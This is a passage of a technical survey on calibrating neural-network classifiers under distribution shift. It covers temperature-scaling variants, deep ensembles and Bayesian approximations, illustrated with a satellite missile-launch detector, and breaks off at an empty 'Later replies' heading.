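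The scheme is much weaker for a two-class detector. The hard version's temperature would normally go to infinity, and average confidence can't fall below 50%, so the blend can at most double the clean temperature, for example from 2 to 4. If confidence doesn't fall on the new data, the correction stays the same, even though a detector with falling accuracy most needs a larger correction in that case.

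### Retraining so that equal scores mean equal risk

*Expectation Consistency Loss* starts from the observation that covariate shift doesn't always spoil calibration. It proves that a calibrated detector stays calibrated under covariate shift if and only if, for every score $s$, the events with that score have the same average launch probability in the old and the new data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(Y{=}1\mid X)\mid s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(Y{=}1\mid X)\mid s\bigr]$$

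The earlier detector breaks this condition because it reported 95% confidence both in clear air and under broken cloud, but was right more often in clear air. If it had reported its true accuracy in each, 99% for clear scenes and 75% for cloudy ones, the mix of weather would not have affected its calibration. The condition is therefore weaker than requiring the old and new images to look alike, as importance weighting tries to make them.

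The method groups events by score, estimates the two averages in each group, and adds the difference between them to the training loss. It therefore has to retrain the network and isn't strictly a post-hoc correction, but it needs no labels from the new data.

The method needs the true launch probability of each event, which nobody knows. An extra output layer, trained on the old labels, estimates this probability. For images from a new sensor, the method therefore relies on an estimate learned from the old sensors. If that estimate is wrong about the new images in the same way as the detector, the two averages can agree while both are wrong.

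The paper tests the method on three collections of digits, two handwritten (MNIST and USPS) and one of photographed house numbers (SVHN). The network gets labelled images from two collections and only unlabelled images from the third. The table gives the ECE on the third collection in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a version that also gets labels from the third collection.

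| Network and third collection | No correction | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Expectation Consistency Loss | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5, USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| DenseNet40, SVHN | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

Temperature scaling changed almost nothing for LeNet-5, and importance weighting did little better. The handwritten digits probably overlap too little with the photographs of house numbers for importance weighting to work.

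The new method had the lowest ECE without labels in all four rows, though not always by much. With LeNet-5 on house numbers, a method based on distributionally robust learning (training against the worst plausible shift) reached 23.7. In another of the nine comparisons, a method that blends pairs of images to imitate the new data had a slightly lower ECE than the new method, 5.0 against 5.3.

An average error of 21 to 38 percentage points is still far too large for an attack detector. The last column shows that labels from the new condition can remove nearly all of the calibration error, but it doesn't show whether the network can then tell the digits apart.

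### With distorted data or several known conditions

Before a satellite launches, there are no new images, labelled or not. One option is to fit the correction on corrupted copies of the old held-out images, whose labels are known. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) proposes two versions. The simpler one corrupts the held-out images at several strengths and fits a single temperature to the pooled set. The other fits a separate temperature for each strength. Once unlabelled new images are available, it uses the temperature from the corrupted set whose average confidence is closest to that of the new images.

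In one example, they warped test images and compared them with six sets pixelated to different degrees. The classifier's average confidence on the fourth set was closest to its average confidence on the warped images, and that set's temperature also gave the lowest calibration error on the warped images, even though warping and pixelation look nothing alike. This suggests that the type of distortion may matter less than how much it lowers confidence.

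The matching depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. Suppose a detector has an average confidence of 80% on both hazy images and images with sun glint, but is right on 78% of the hazy images and only 50% of the glint images. If haze is the simulated distortion and glint is the new condition, the method will choose the haze temperature and leave the detector badly overconfident on the glint images.

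Fitting a temperature only on distorted images also worsens calibration on ordinary ones. Zou and colleagues found that methods of this kind improved calibration on some shifted data sets but made it significantly worse on clean data. A warning system corrected this way might be underconfident on most days but less overconfident on unusual ones. Some designers would accept that, but an operator who often sees real launches reported at 70% may start to treat every 70% report as a launch.

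Real data from several known conditions are a more natural source than artificial distortions. Engineers could fit a temperature for each satellite in service. If the results were 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, they could reasonably hope that a similar satellite would need about 2. If the results were 1.5, 3 and 12, they would be a poor guide to the next satellite, which would be useful to know before launch. With only a handful of satellites, even close agreement is weak evidence about one with a new kind of sensor.

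### A separate temperature for each input

Standard temperature scaling applies the same temperature to a familiar clear-sky launch and a strange streak. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that predicts a temperature for each image instead. It models the trained network's features as a set of clusters, one for each class. A small second network then converts the image's likelihood under each cluster into a single temperature. In the paper's plots, images near the centre of a cluster contributed little to the calibration error, and misclassified images lay far from the centre.

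They train this add-on on held-out data, which is essential. A network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, and for a correct prediction the NLL is lowest when the temperature is close to zero. An add-on trained on those images would therefore learn to make every prediction almost certain. Held-out data also includes images the network gets wrong, for which a high temperature is better.

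Joy and colleagues report lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling on both clean and corrupted photographs, although they describe the work as still in progress. Their method gives each event its own temperature, so it can change the order of the events, which a single temperature cannot do. For example, a strange event with a logit of 6 and a temperature of 15 gets a probability of 60%, while a familiar-looking event with a logit of 3 and a temperature of 2 gets 82%. The method still cannot move an event's probability across one half, because every temperature is positive.

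The add-on was trained only on familiar kinds of images, so its temperature for a new kind is an extrapolation too. It also depends on the new image having unusual features, so if haze barely changes the features, the predicted temperature will barely change, even if accuracy has fallen a lot.

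## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, whereas temperature scaling corrects those of a single network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The hope is that the networks will agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where they don't. Averaging can also move a probability across one half, which temperature scaling cannot do. For example, if one network gives a glint a 95% probability of being a launch and four others each give it 10%, the average is 27%.

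### Training the members and measuring their disagreement

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a network design and the number of members, $M$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest five.
2. Give each member different random starting weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, in a different random order, with a proper score such as NLL as the loss.
4. Run every member on each new event and average their probabilities, $\bar{p}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$.
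5. Record how far the members' probabilities differ.

The original method also included an optional step, adversarial training, which adds training examples altered slightly to raise the loss. It helped on some data sets, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

The average alone doesn't show why a detector is uncertain, but entropy can help. For a launch probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

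$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 0 when $p$ is 0 or 100%. The entropy of the averaged probability splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar{p})}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far a member's probabilities are from the average. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up the divergences without dividing by $M$, so their figure for five members is five times as large.) Researchers often treat the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Here are three ensembles of five members:

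| Members' launch probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.56, 0.56, 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

An ensemble's average can be 56% because all five members give 56%, which suggests that the signal is ambiguous, or because their outputs range from 10% to 95%, which suggests that the training data are insufficient to determine the answer. A detector should therefore report the disagreement among members along with the average.

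Suppose the event in the last row is a kind of glint that was not in any member's training data. The ensemble is confidently wrong, giving it a 91% probability of being a launch. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the member at 0.60. The other four average 98%, with a disagreement of 0.003. A system set to flag events with a disagreement above 0.2 would flag the event with the scattered predictions but not the glint.

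### Why members differ, and why they share mistakes

Many different sets of weights fit a network's training data about equally well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from different starting weights reach very different solutions. The final weights of two such networks were almost unrelated, and the networks often gave different answers to the same image. Versions saved during a single training run gave much more similar answers, as did networks made by randomly varying one trained network's weights. Combining five saved versions of one network therefore helps much less than combining five separately trained networks.

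Fort and colleagues also tested networks on unfamiliar data, training them on images of animals and vehicles and then showing them photographs of house numbers. Separately trained networks disagreed more than versions from a single run, scoring 0.384 compared with 0.153 on a version of the disagreement measure above. This matters because averaging networks that give similar answers does little to reduce overconfidence.

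Separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagreed less often than they would if their errors were independent. For example, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time would disagree on 18% of events if their errors were independent, and both would be wrong on only 1%. If they instead disagreed on 8% of events, both would be wrong on 6%.

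Shared training data are one reason the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Any network that had learned those digits well would probably confuse the two.

Whether the members disagree under shift therefore depends largely on how many different rules would have worked on the training data. Suppose that every launch in the training set was bright and accelerated steadily, and that nothing else in the set did either of these things. A network could learn to rely on brightness, acceleration or both. If the members rely on different cues, they will disagree about a bright glint that doesn't accelerate. If brightness is much easier to learn, every member may rely on it, and they will probably all classify the glint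 as a launch. A shared architecture makes this more likely, because the same cues tend to be easy for every member to learn.

### Averaging calibrated members can make an ensemble underconfident

Several early studies found that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that averaging makes predictions less confident in general, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. For two classes, they define a "deviation from calibration" score:

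$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a launch and 0 otherwise. The term $p(1-p)$ is the squared error to expect if the stated probability is correct. The score is therefore zero for a calibrated detector, positive for one that is overconfident on average and negative for one that is underconfident. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{DC}(p_m) - 2V$$

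where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for an event, averaged over all events. If every member is calibrated, their scores are all zero. The ensemble's score is then $-2V$, so the ensemble is underconfident unless the members are identical.

Two ensemble members may use different evidence, and averaging their probabilities doesn't combine that evidence. Suppose half of all events are launches, and two networks rely on independent cues that each favour a launch by 4 to 1. Each network gives a launch a probability of 80%. Together the cues favour a launch by 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%.

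The effect was large when Rahaman and Thiery trained ResNets on CIFAR-100. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%. The uncorrected networks were overconfident, and averaging lowered ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. But after temperature scaling cut the individual networks' ECE to 2.1%, averaging raised it to 13.2%.

Wu and Gales (2021) explain this in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* No member gives the ensemble's chosen class a higher probability than it gives its own first choice, so the ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. If the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident. The proof covers averages over all events, and Wu and Gales say the theory for individual confidence levels is incomplete. On CIFAR-100, ensembles of calibrated members were underconfident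 for all three designs they plotted. But an uncorrected ensemble of 121-layer DenseNets had an ECE of only 1.6%, and correcting it made almost no difference.

They also prove that if each member's launch probabilities add up to the right number of launches, the ensemble's do too. The ensemble's errors must then cancel, typically because it underestimates the probability of likely launches and overestimates that of unlikely ones. A warning system could therefore give slightly inflated probabilities to thousands of harmless tracks.

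Members that are calibrated on clean data are usually overconfident on a new sensor. In the formula for DC, averaging subtracts $2V$ from the members' average score, but $2V$ need not equal the amount of overconfidence. For a set of glints that all get the probabilities in the table's last row, the members' average score is 0.78 and $2V$ is 0.05, so averaging removes only about 6% of the overconfidence.

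Rahaman and Thiery observed something similar in ensembles trained on 1,000 small photographs. Farther from the training data, the ensembles' predictions became less certain, but their accuracy fell faster, so overconfidence still grew. They also found a case where averaging hurt calibration on noisy images. The members, trained with mixup, had an average ECE of 6.6%, while the ensemble's was 15.1%. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. An ensemble can therefore be overconfident or underconfident under shift, depending on how its members were trained.

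In tests on real shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling improved calibration on both clean and shifted data, whichever correction they used. They recommend calibrating the members before averaging when shift is likely, whereas Rahaman and Thiery recommend calibrating the average. The two papers' results may be compatible, because averaging lowers confidence, which makes an ensemble underconfident on clean data but can offset some of its members' overconfidence on shifted data.

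### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that ensembles outperform their members, but question whether disagreement among the members provides anything that a better single network could not. They trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each from five random starts, and tested them on newly collected photographs, a related image collection and artificially corrupted images.

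As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted images. Abe and colleagues then compared clean and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain. Disagreement was almost the same on both, with differences that were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen under shift because the individual members had become less certain, and it gave little extra warning that the images were unfamiliar. If the same holds for a new satellite, an ensemble will give little warning about events on which its members are individually confident, such as the glint in the example.

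They also compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (summed over the classes) of 0.084 on clean images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. The two models also tended to improve on a single small ResNet on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the clean set and 0.76 on the new one. Across many more networks, ensembles performed about as well on shifted data as single networks with the same performance on clean data, whether measured by accuracy, NLL, Brier score or a squared version of calibration error. They left ordinary ECE out of the comparison because a network's ECE on clean data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data.

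Ensembles are still useful. For any event, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities. In the scattered example the variance is 0.12, so the ensemble scores 0.19 against the members' average of 0.31 if the event is a launch, and 0.31 against 0.43 if it isn't. Abe and colleagues add that it isn't always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble. This may be especially hard for an attack detector, since a larger network could easily overfit a small collection of launches.

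The shifts in these experiments were also fairly mild, because the new images still belonged to classes the models were trained on. Ensemble members might disagree more about an entirely new kind of event than we would expect from their individual uncertainty.

Recent work has not settled the matter. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the data determine the prior (the initial weighting of possible networks). It disputes the view that ensembles are only a rough approximation, but it doesn't overturn the measurements by Abe and colleagues, because an average can be exact for such a prior and still give a new glint a 91% launch probability. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, cites the paper by Abe and colleagues as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard.

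### Building an ensemble for an attack detector

An ensemble with five members gives most of the average benefit. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet, NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, most measures stopped improving at about 15 members.

The gains level off partly because members share errors. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

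$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce the variance only to $0.84\sigma^2$, and no number of members can reduce it below $0.8\sigma^2$.

Five members may still be too few for the events on which they disagree most. In the scattered example, the standard error of the average is 0.17, so another five random starts could easily have given 40% or 70% instead of 56%. Twenty members would halve that error. More members would not correct the prediction for the glint if most networks of that design give it a probability near 99%.

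Most builders average the members' probabilities, but one can also average their logits and convert the result into a probability. For the glint, this gives 97% instead of 91%, because the very confident members have large logits that outweigh that of the less confident one. The difference can be greater on extreme inputs, because each ReLU network normally gives one class a probability near 100% as a signal gets stronger. If three of five members approach 100% and two approach 0%, the averaged probability approaches 60%, while averaging the logits still usually gives a probability near 0% or 100%. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer for a new sensor, although it can add to underconfidence on clean data.

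Builders can try to make the members differ more. One common method, bagging, trains each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct events. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made results worse, and losing about a third of the real launches is a serious problem for a detector that has few to train on. Another option is to leave a different satellite out of each member's training data. Disagreement among the members might then show how much the answer depends on the choice of satellites, but each member would again have less data.

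Mixing architectures has brought little benefit so far. Abe and colleagues combined networks with different architectures but similar accuracy, and these ensembles were no more robust than single networks. Wu and Gales combined four architectures and reached 83.75% accuracy, compared with 83.45% for the best single-architecture ensemble.

Members that use different infrared bands could help more, because a glint that looks like a plume in one band may not in another. A radar is even more independent. But a plain average can dilute such evidence. If four members give the glint 99% and one that uses another band gives it 5%, the average is still 80%. The disagreement is 0.60, higher than in any row of the table, so the system should at least show the disagreement to the operator.

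An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times the computation, memory and storage of one network. At a ground station this may matter little, especially if the detector classifies tracks from a few dozen features instead of full images. On a satellite, power, memory and cooling are all limited. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, running five in turn takes 100 milliseconds.

Distillation avoids running several networks by training a single one to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The distilled network has no members whose disagreement can be measured, and its output for a new sensor is again one network's extrapolation. Another option is to run one network on the satellite and send the events it selects to a full ensemble on the ground. The threshold for sending an event would have to be low, because the ensemble can't detect a launch that the first network doesn't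 send.

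## Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few networks equally, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages over every possible setting of one network's weights, counting each in proportion to how plausible the training data make it. As with an ensemble, the average should become less certain on inputs unlike the training data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a modern network, and the approximations behave quite differently from one another on unfamiliar data. The most faithful approximation so far has been one of the least accurate at classifying corrupted images.

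### The posterior average

Let $w$ be a complete set of weights and $D$ the training data. The prior, $p(w)$, states how plausible $w$ is before training, and is usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, $p(D\mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the correct training labels. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the probability of $w$ in light of the data:

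$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The probability of a label $y$ for a new input $x$ is then the posterior average

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose there were only three possible settings, equally plausible beforehand, with likelihoods in the ratio 6:3:1. Their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they give a strange streak launch probabilities of 95%, 50% and 10%, the posterior average is 73%. Ordinary training would keep the first setting and report 95%. (With weight decay, ordinary training looks for the single most probable setting, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution.)

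### Long sampling runs as a yardstick

A real network can have millions of weights, and the integral has no closed-form solution. Trying every setting of the weights is also infeasible, since a million weights with two possible values each would allow $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings. The usual approach is to draw a manageable number of settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by treating the current weights as the position of a particle that slides over a surface shaped by the posterior. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for errors along the way. Given enough time, the accepted points follow the true posterior, but every step requires a pass through the whole training set.

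*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's specialised chips. For a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The paper uses HMC to find out what a nearly exact posterior average would predict, and doesn't propose it as a practical method. Nobody can prove that such a run has covered the whole posterior. Separate runs gave similar predictions for most images, although some individual weights had clearly not converged.

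The samples also show how averaging can correct overconfidence. For some test images, the correct class received a probability near 1 from some sampled networks and near 0 from others. Averaging these nearly certain predictions produced a less confident one.

### Cheaper approximations

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so running the same event 30 times gives 30 slightly different probabilities to average. The method is easy to add to a network that already uses dropout, but the spread of the probabilities depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer usually picks.

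Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own Gaussian and treats all the weights as independent. Training adjusts the means and variances of these Gaussians, together called $q$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards fitting the training labels, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The network learns two numbers for each weight instead of one.

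The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around the final weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly. For a single weight, the weight's variance is 1 divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.25 gives 2. For many weights, the calculation requires inverting a matrix of curvatures, which has a trillion entries for a million weights, so engineers simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer.

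SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights that training passes through near its end, fits a Gaussian to them and draws samples from it.

As usually applied, variational inference, Laplace and SWAG each describe the region around one solution, whereas an ensemble finds several. That may be why ensembles came closer to HMC than variational inference did when Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared them. On corrupted photographs, an ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as HMC 79% of the time, compared with 75% for mean-field variational inference. One HMC run agreed with the average of two others 86% of the time.

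### How uncertain weights lower confidence

If the weights are uncertain, so is the logit they produce. Suppose it has a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Averaging the sigmoid over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but the sigmoid has nearly the same shape as $\Phi$, the cumulative curve of the standard Gaussian:

$$\sigma(a)\approx\Phi\!\left(a\sqrt{\pi/8}\right)$$

The average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula, and converting the result back into a sigmoid gives

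$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

For an event with $m=6$, the launch probability is 0.998 when $v=0$, 0.88 when $v=20$ and 0.72 when $v=100$.

The square root works like a temperature that depends on the event. It is about 3 when $v=20$ and 6.3 when $v=100$. The variance should be small for events that resemble the training data and large for strange ones, so confidence should drop mainly on strange events. But like any temperature, the square root can't move a probability across one half, so a glint with a mean logit of 6 stays a predicted launch however uncertain the weights are. It also raises low probabilities towards one half. At $v=20$, a harmless track with a mean logit of −6 goes from 0.2% to 12%, which could overwhelm operators with false warnings if a new satellite made every track look strange.

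This restriction comes from the formula. Averaging probabilities over sampled settings can give a result on the other side of one half from the probability at the mean logit. For example, if five settings give logits of 20, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean logit is 3.2, which corresponds to a probability of 96%, but the average probability is only 42%.

### A ceiling on confidence far from the training data

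Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used the formula to analyse how ReLU networks become almost certain about extreme inputs. As an input grows along a ray, the mean logit eventually grows in proportion to it. If the weights are uncertain, the logit's standard deviation does too. The numerator and denominator of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so their ratio approaches a constant.

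The earlier detector with logit $0.8a+1$, where $a$ is the signal strength, shows the effect. If the slope of 0.8 is uncertain, with standard deviation $s$, then $v=s^2a^2$. The table gives the launch probability.

| Signal $a$ | Slope known exactly | $s=0.5$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The probability no longer approaches 1, but with $s=0.5$ it stays high, at 93%, for a signal a hundred times brighter than normal. A larger $s$ lowers this limit but also reduces confidence at normal brightness by 11 percentage points.

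Kristiadi and colleagues prove that two-class networks have a ceiling on confidence even if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. They tested this on four two-class tasks, each made from two easily confused classes in a standard data set, using random-noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. Ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on the noise, and temperature scaling barely reduced it. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered average confidence to between 51% and 68%.

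It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 94–100% to 67–81%. On the handwritten-digit task, confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. That is probably too low, because the method doesn't change the network's decisions and networks normally tell two digits apart far more than 79% of the time. The experiment also somewhat favored the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior to give high confidence on ordinary images and low confidence on random noise, then tested on brighter random noise.

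Their experiments with more classes include a milder and more realistic shift. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on photographs of house numbers, the last-layer version reduced its average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, while confidence on familiar photographs fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%. With handwritten digits, though, the last-layer version was still 99.9% confident about the extreme noise. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced this to 56%, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

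*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, addresses the problem that a ceiling below 1 can still be too high. It adds an infinite set of features to the network, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The denominator then grows faster than the numerator, and the probability falls toward one half. If the variance in the example were $0.25a^3$, the launch probability would be 0.85 at $a=1$, 0.71 at $a=10$ and 0.56 at $a=100$.

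### A dead pixel that becomes active

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more faithful posterior average can be worse than a single ordinary network on unfamiliar data, although the results above suggest it should be safer. They explain why using the example of a dead pixel, which is zero in every training image.

Call the pixel's value $x_k$ and its weight $w_k$. In training, $w_kx_k$ is always zero, so $w_k$ has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights, then

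$$p(w_k,w_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_k)$$

The posterior for $w_k$ is therefore its prior, so every sampled network has a random weight on that pixel. These weights have no effect while the pixel is zero. In ordinary training, weight decay instead pushes the unused weight to zero.

Suppose a new sensor activates 100 such pixels, each with a value of 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. In a single-layer Bayesian detector, these pixels add noise with a variance of 100 to the logit. An obvious launch with a logit of 6 then gets a probability of 72%, although the extra pixels have nothing to do with launches. They don't affect the ordinary detector, which still gives 99.8%.

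In this simple detector, the noise averages to zero and can't change the predicted class. In a deep network, noise can shift a unit's average output, because a ReLU blocks negative noise and passes positive noise on. If a unit's input should be zero but has noise with a standard deviation of 10, its output averages about 4. Later layers use this wrong value, and the network can become inaccurate as well as uncertain.

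The same argument applies to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant across the training set. If the old ground software subtracts each image's average brightness, the pixels of every training image add up to zero. Data from a new satellite whose software skips that step would break the pattern. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a dead pixel at the edge affects them less. But they depend in the same way on patterns within small patches. Noise breaks these patterns, but moving the whole image sideways doesn't.

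### What the experiments found

The HMC study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had already shown the failure. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The corrupted column averages over 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples by adding random noise to ordinary training steps, which takes little compute.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
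|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. The gap was widest for some individual corruptions, such as strong pixelation, where HMC classified 44% of images correctly and an ordinary network 69%.

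Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues then tested their explanation by adding noise to handwritten digits. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training data varied least sharply reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network's. With noise along the 50 directions of most variation, the two networks performed about equally well. This is strong evidence that the mechanism is real, at least in small networks, the only ones they could feasibly run.

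Most of these results concern accuracy, and the evidence on calibration is more favorable to Bayesian networks. The small networks sampled with HMC had a lower ECE, averaged over corruptions, than a single ordinary network. But they were much worse calibrated than ensembles under strong corruption, and worse calibrated than the single network on the most heavily pixelated images and under one type of noise.

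Small training sets cause a similar problem, because with few examples there are many directions in which the data happen not to vary. After training on 50 digits, the Bayesian network had 53% accuracy and the ordinary one 66%. At 1,000 digits their accuracy was equal. With only a few dozen recorded launches to train on, a Bayesian detector might well be less accurate than an ordinary one.

One could defend the Bayesian network's uncertainty, since the training data contain no evidence about a pixel that was never active. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues answer that a good account of uncertainty shouldn't imply high uncertainty about an image that is still clearly recognisable. I think the disagreement comes down to the prior. Giving each weight an independent Gaussian prior amounts to assuming that a dead pixel could carry as much evidence as any other, and few engineers believe that about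 the corner of an image.

### Why rougher approximations do better

The methods in the table that need less compute avoid much of this damage because they stay close to ordinary training. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG both start from ordinary training with weight decay, which pushes useless weights towards zero, and each member of an ensemble is a network trained in the ordinary way.

Mean-field variational inference avoids this problem for a different reason. Suppose two pixels are always equal in training, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, to within 0.1, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The true posterior leaves the difference between the weights almost unconstrained, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can keep the sum precise only by making each weight precise. This gives the difference a standard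 deviation of 0.14, which is ten times too small. If a new sensor makes the two pixels differ, this underestimate keeps the noise out of the predictions. It doesn't protect against a pixel that was always zero in training, because the approximation can match the prior on that pixel's weight exactly.

Good results from these methods on corrupted images are weak evidence for Bayesian averaging itself, because part of the methods' robustness comes from the ways they depart from it.

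### Changing the prior

The remedy that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose is a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the first layer's weights the distribution

$$p(w^{1})=\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training data have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. For a dead pixel only $\epsilon$ remains. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 reactivated pixels would add a variance of 0.01 to the logit instead of 100, and the launch would keep its 99.8%.

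With this prior, the Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 matched ensembles fairly consistently on ECE and log-likelihood, but they did worse than an ordinary network when the corruption changed the contrast. The prior also didn't help when ten pixels identified the label in the training data but not in the test data, because those pixels varied a lot in training and so received a large prior variance.

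EmpCov makes the network ignore anything in the input that never varied in training. This is sensible for a dead corner pixel, but wrong for a channel that was blank on the old satellite and carries useful infrared data on the new one. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, note that an older prior by the statistician Arnold Zellner does the opposite and enlarges the weights in directions with little variance. They suspect that EmpCov suits images better, but the right choice depends on what those directions contain.

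### Later replies

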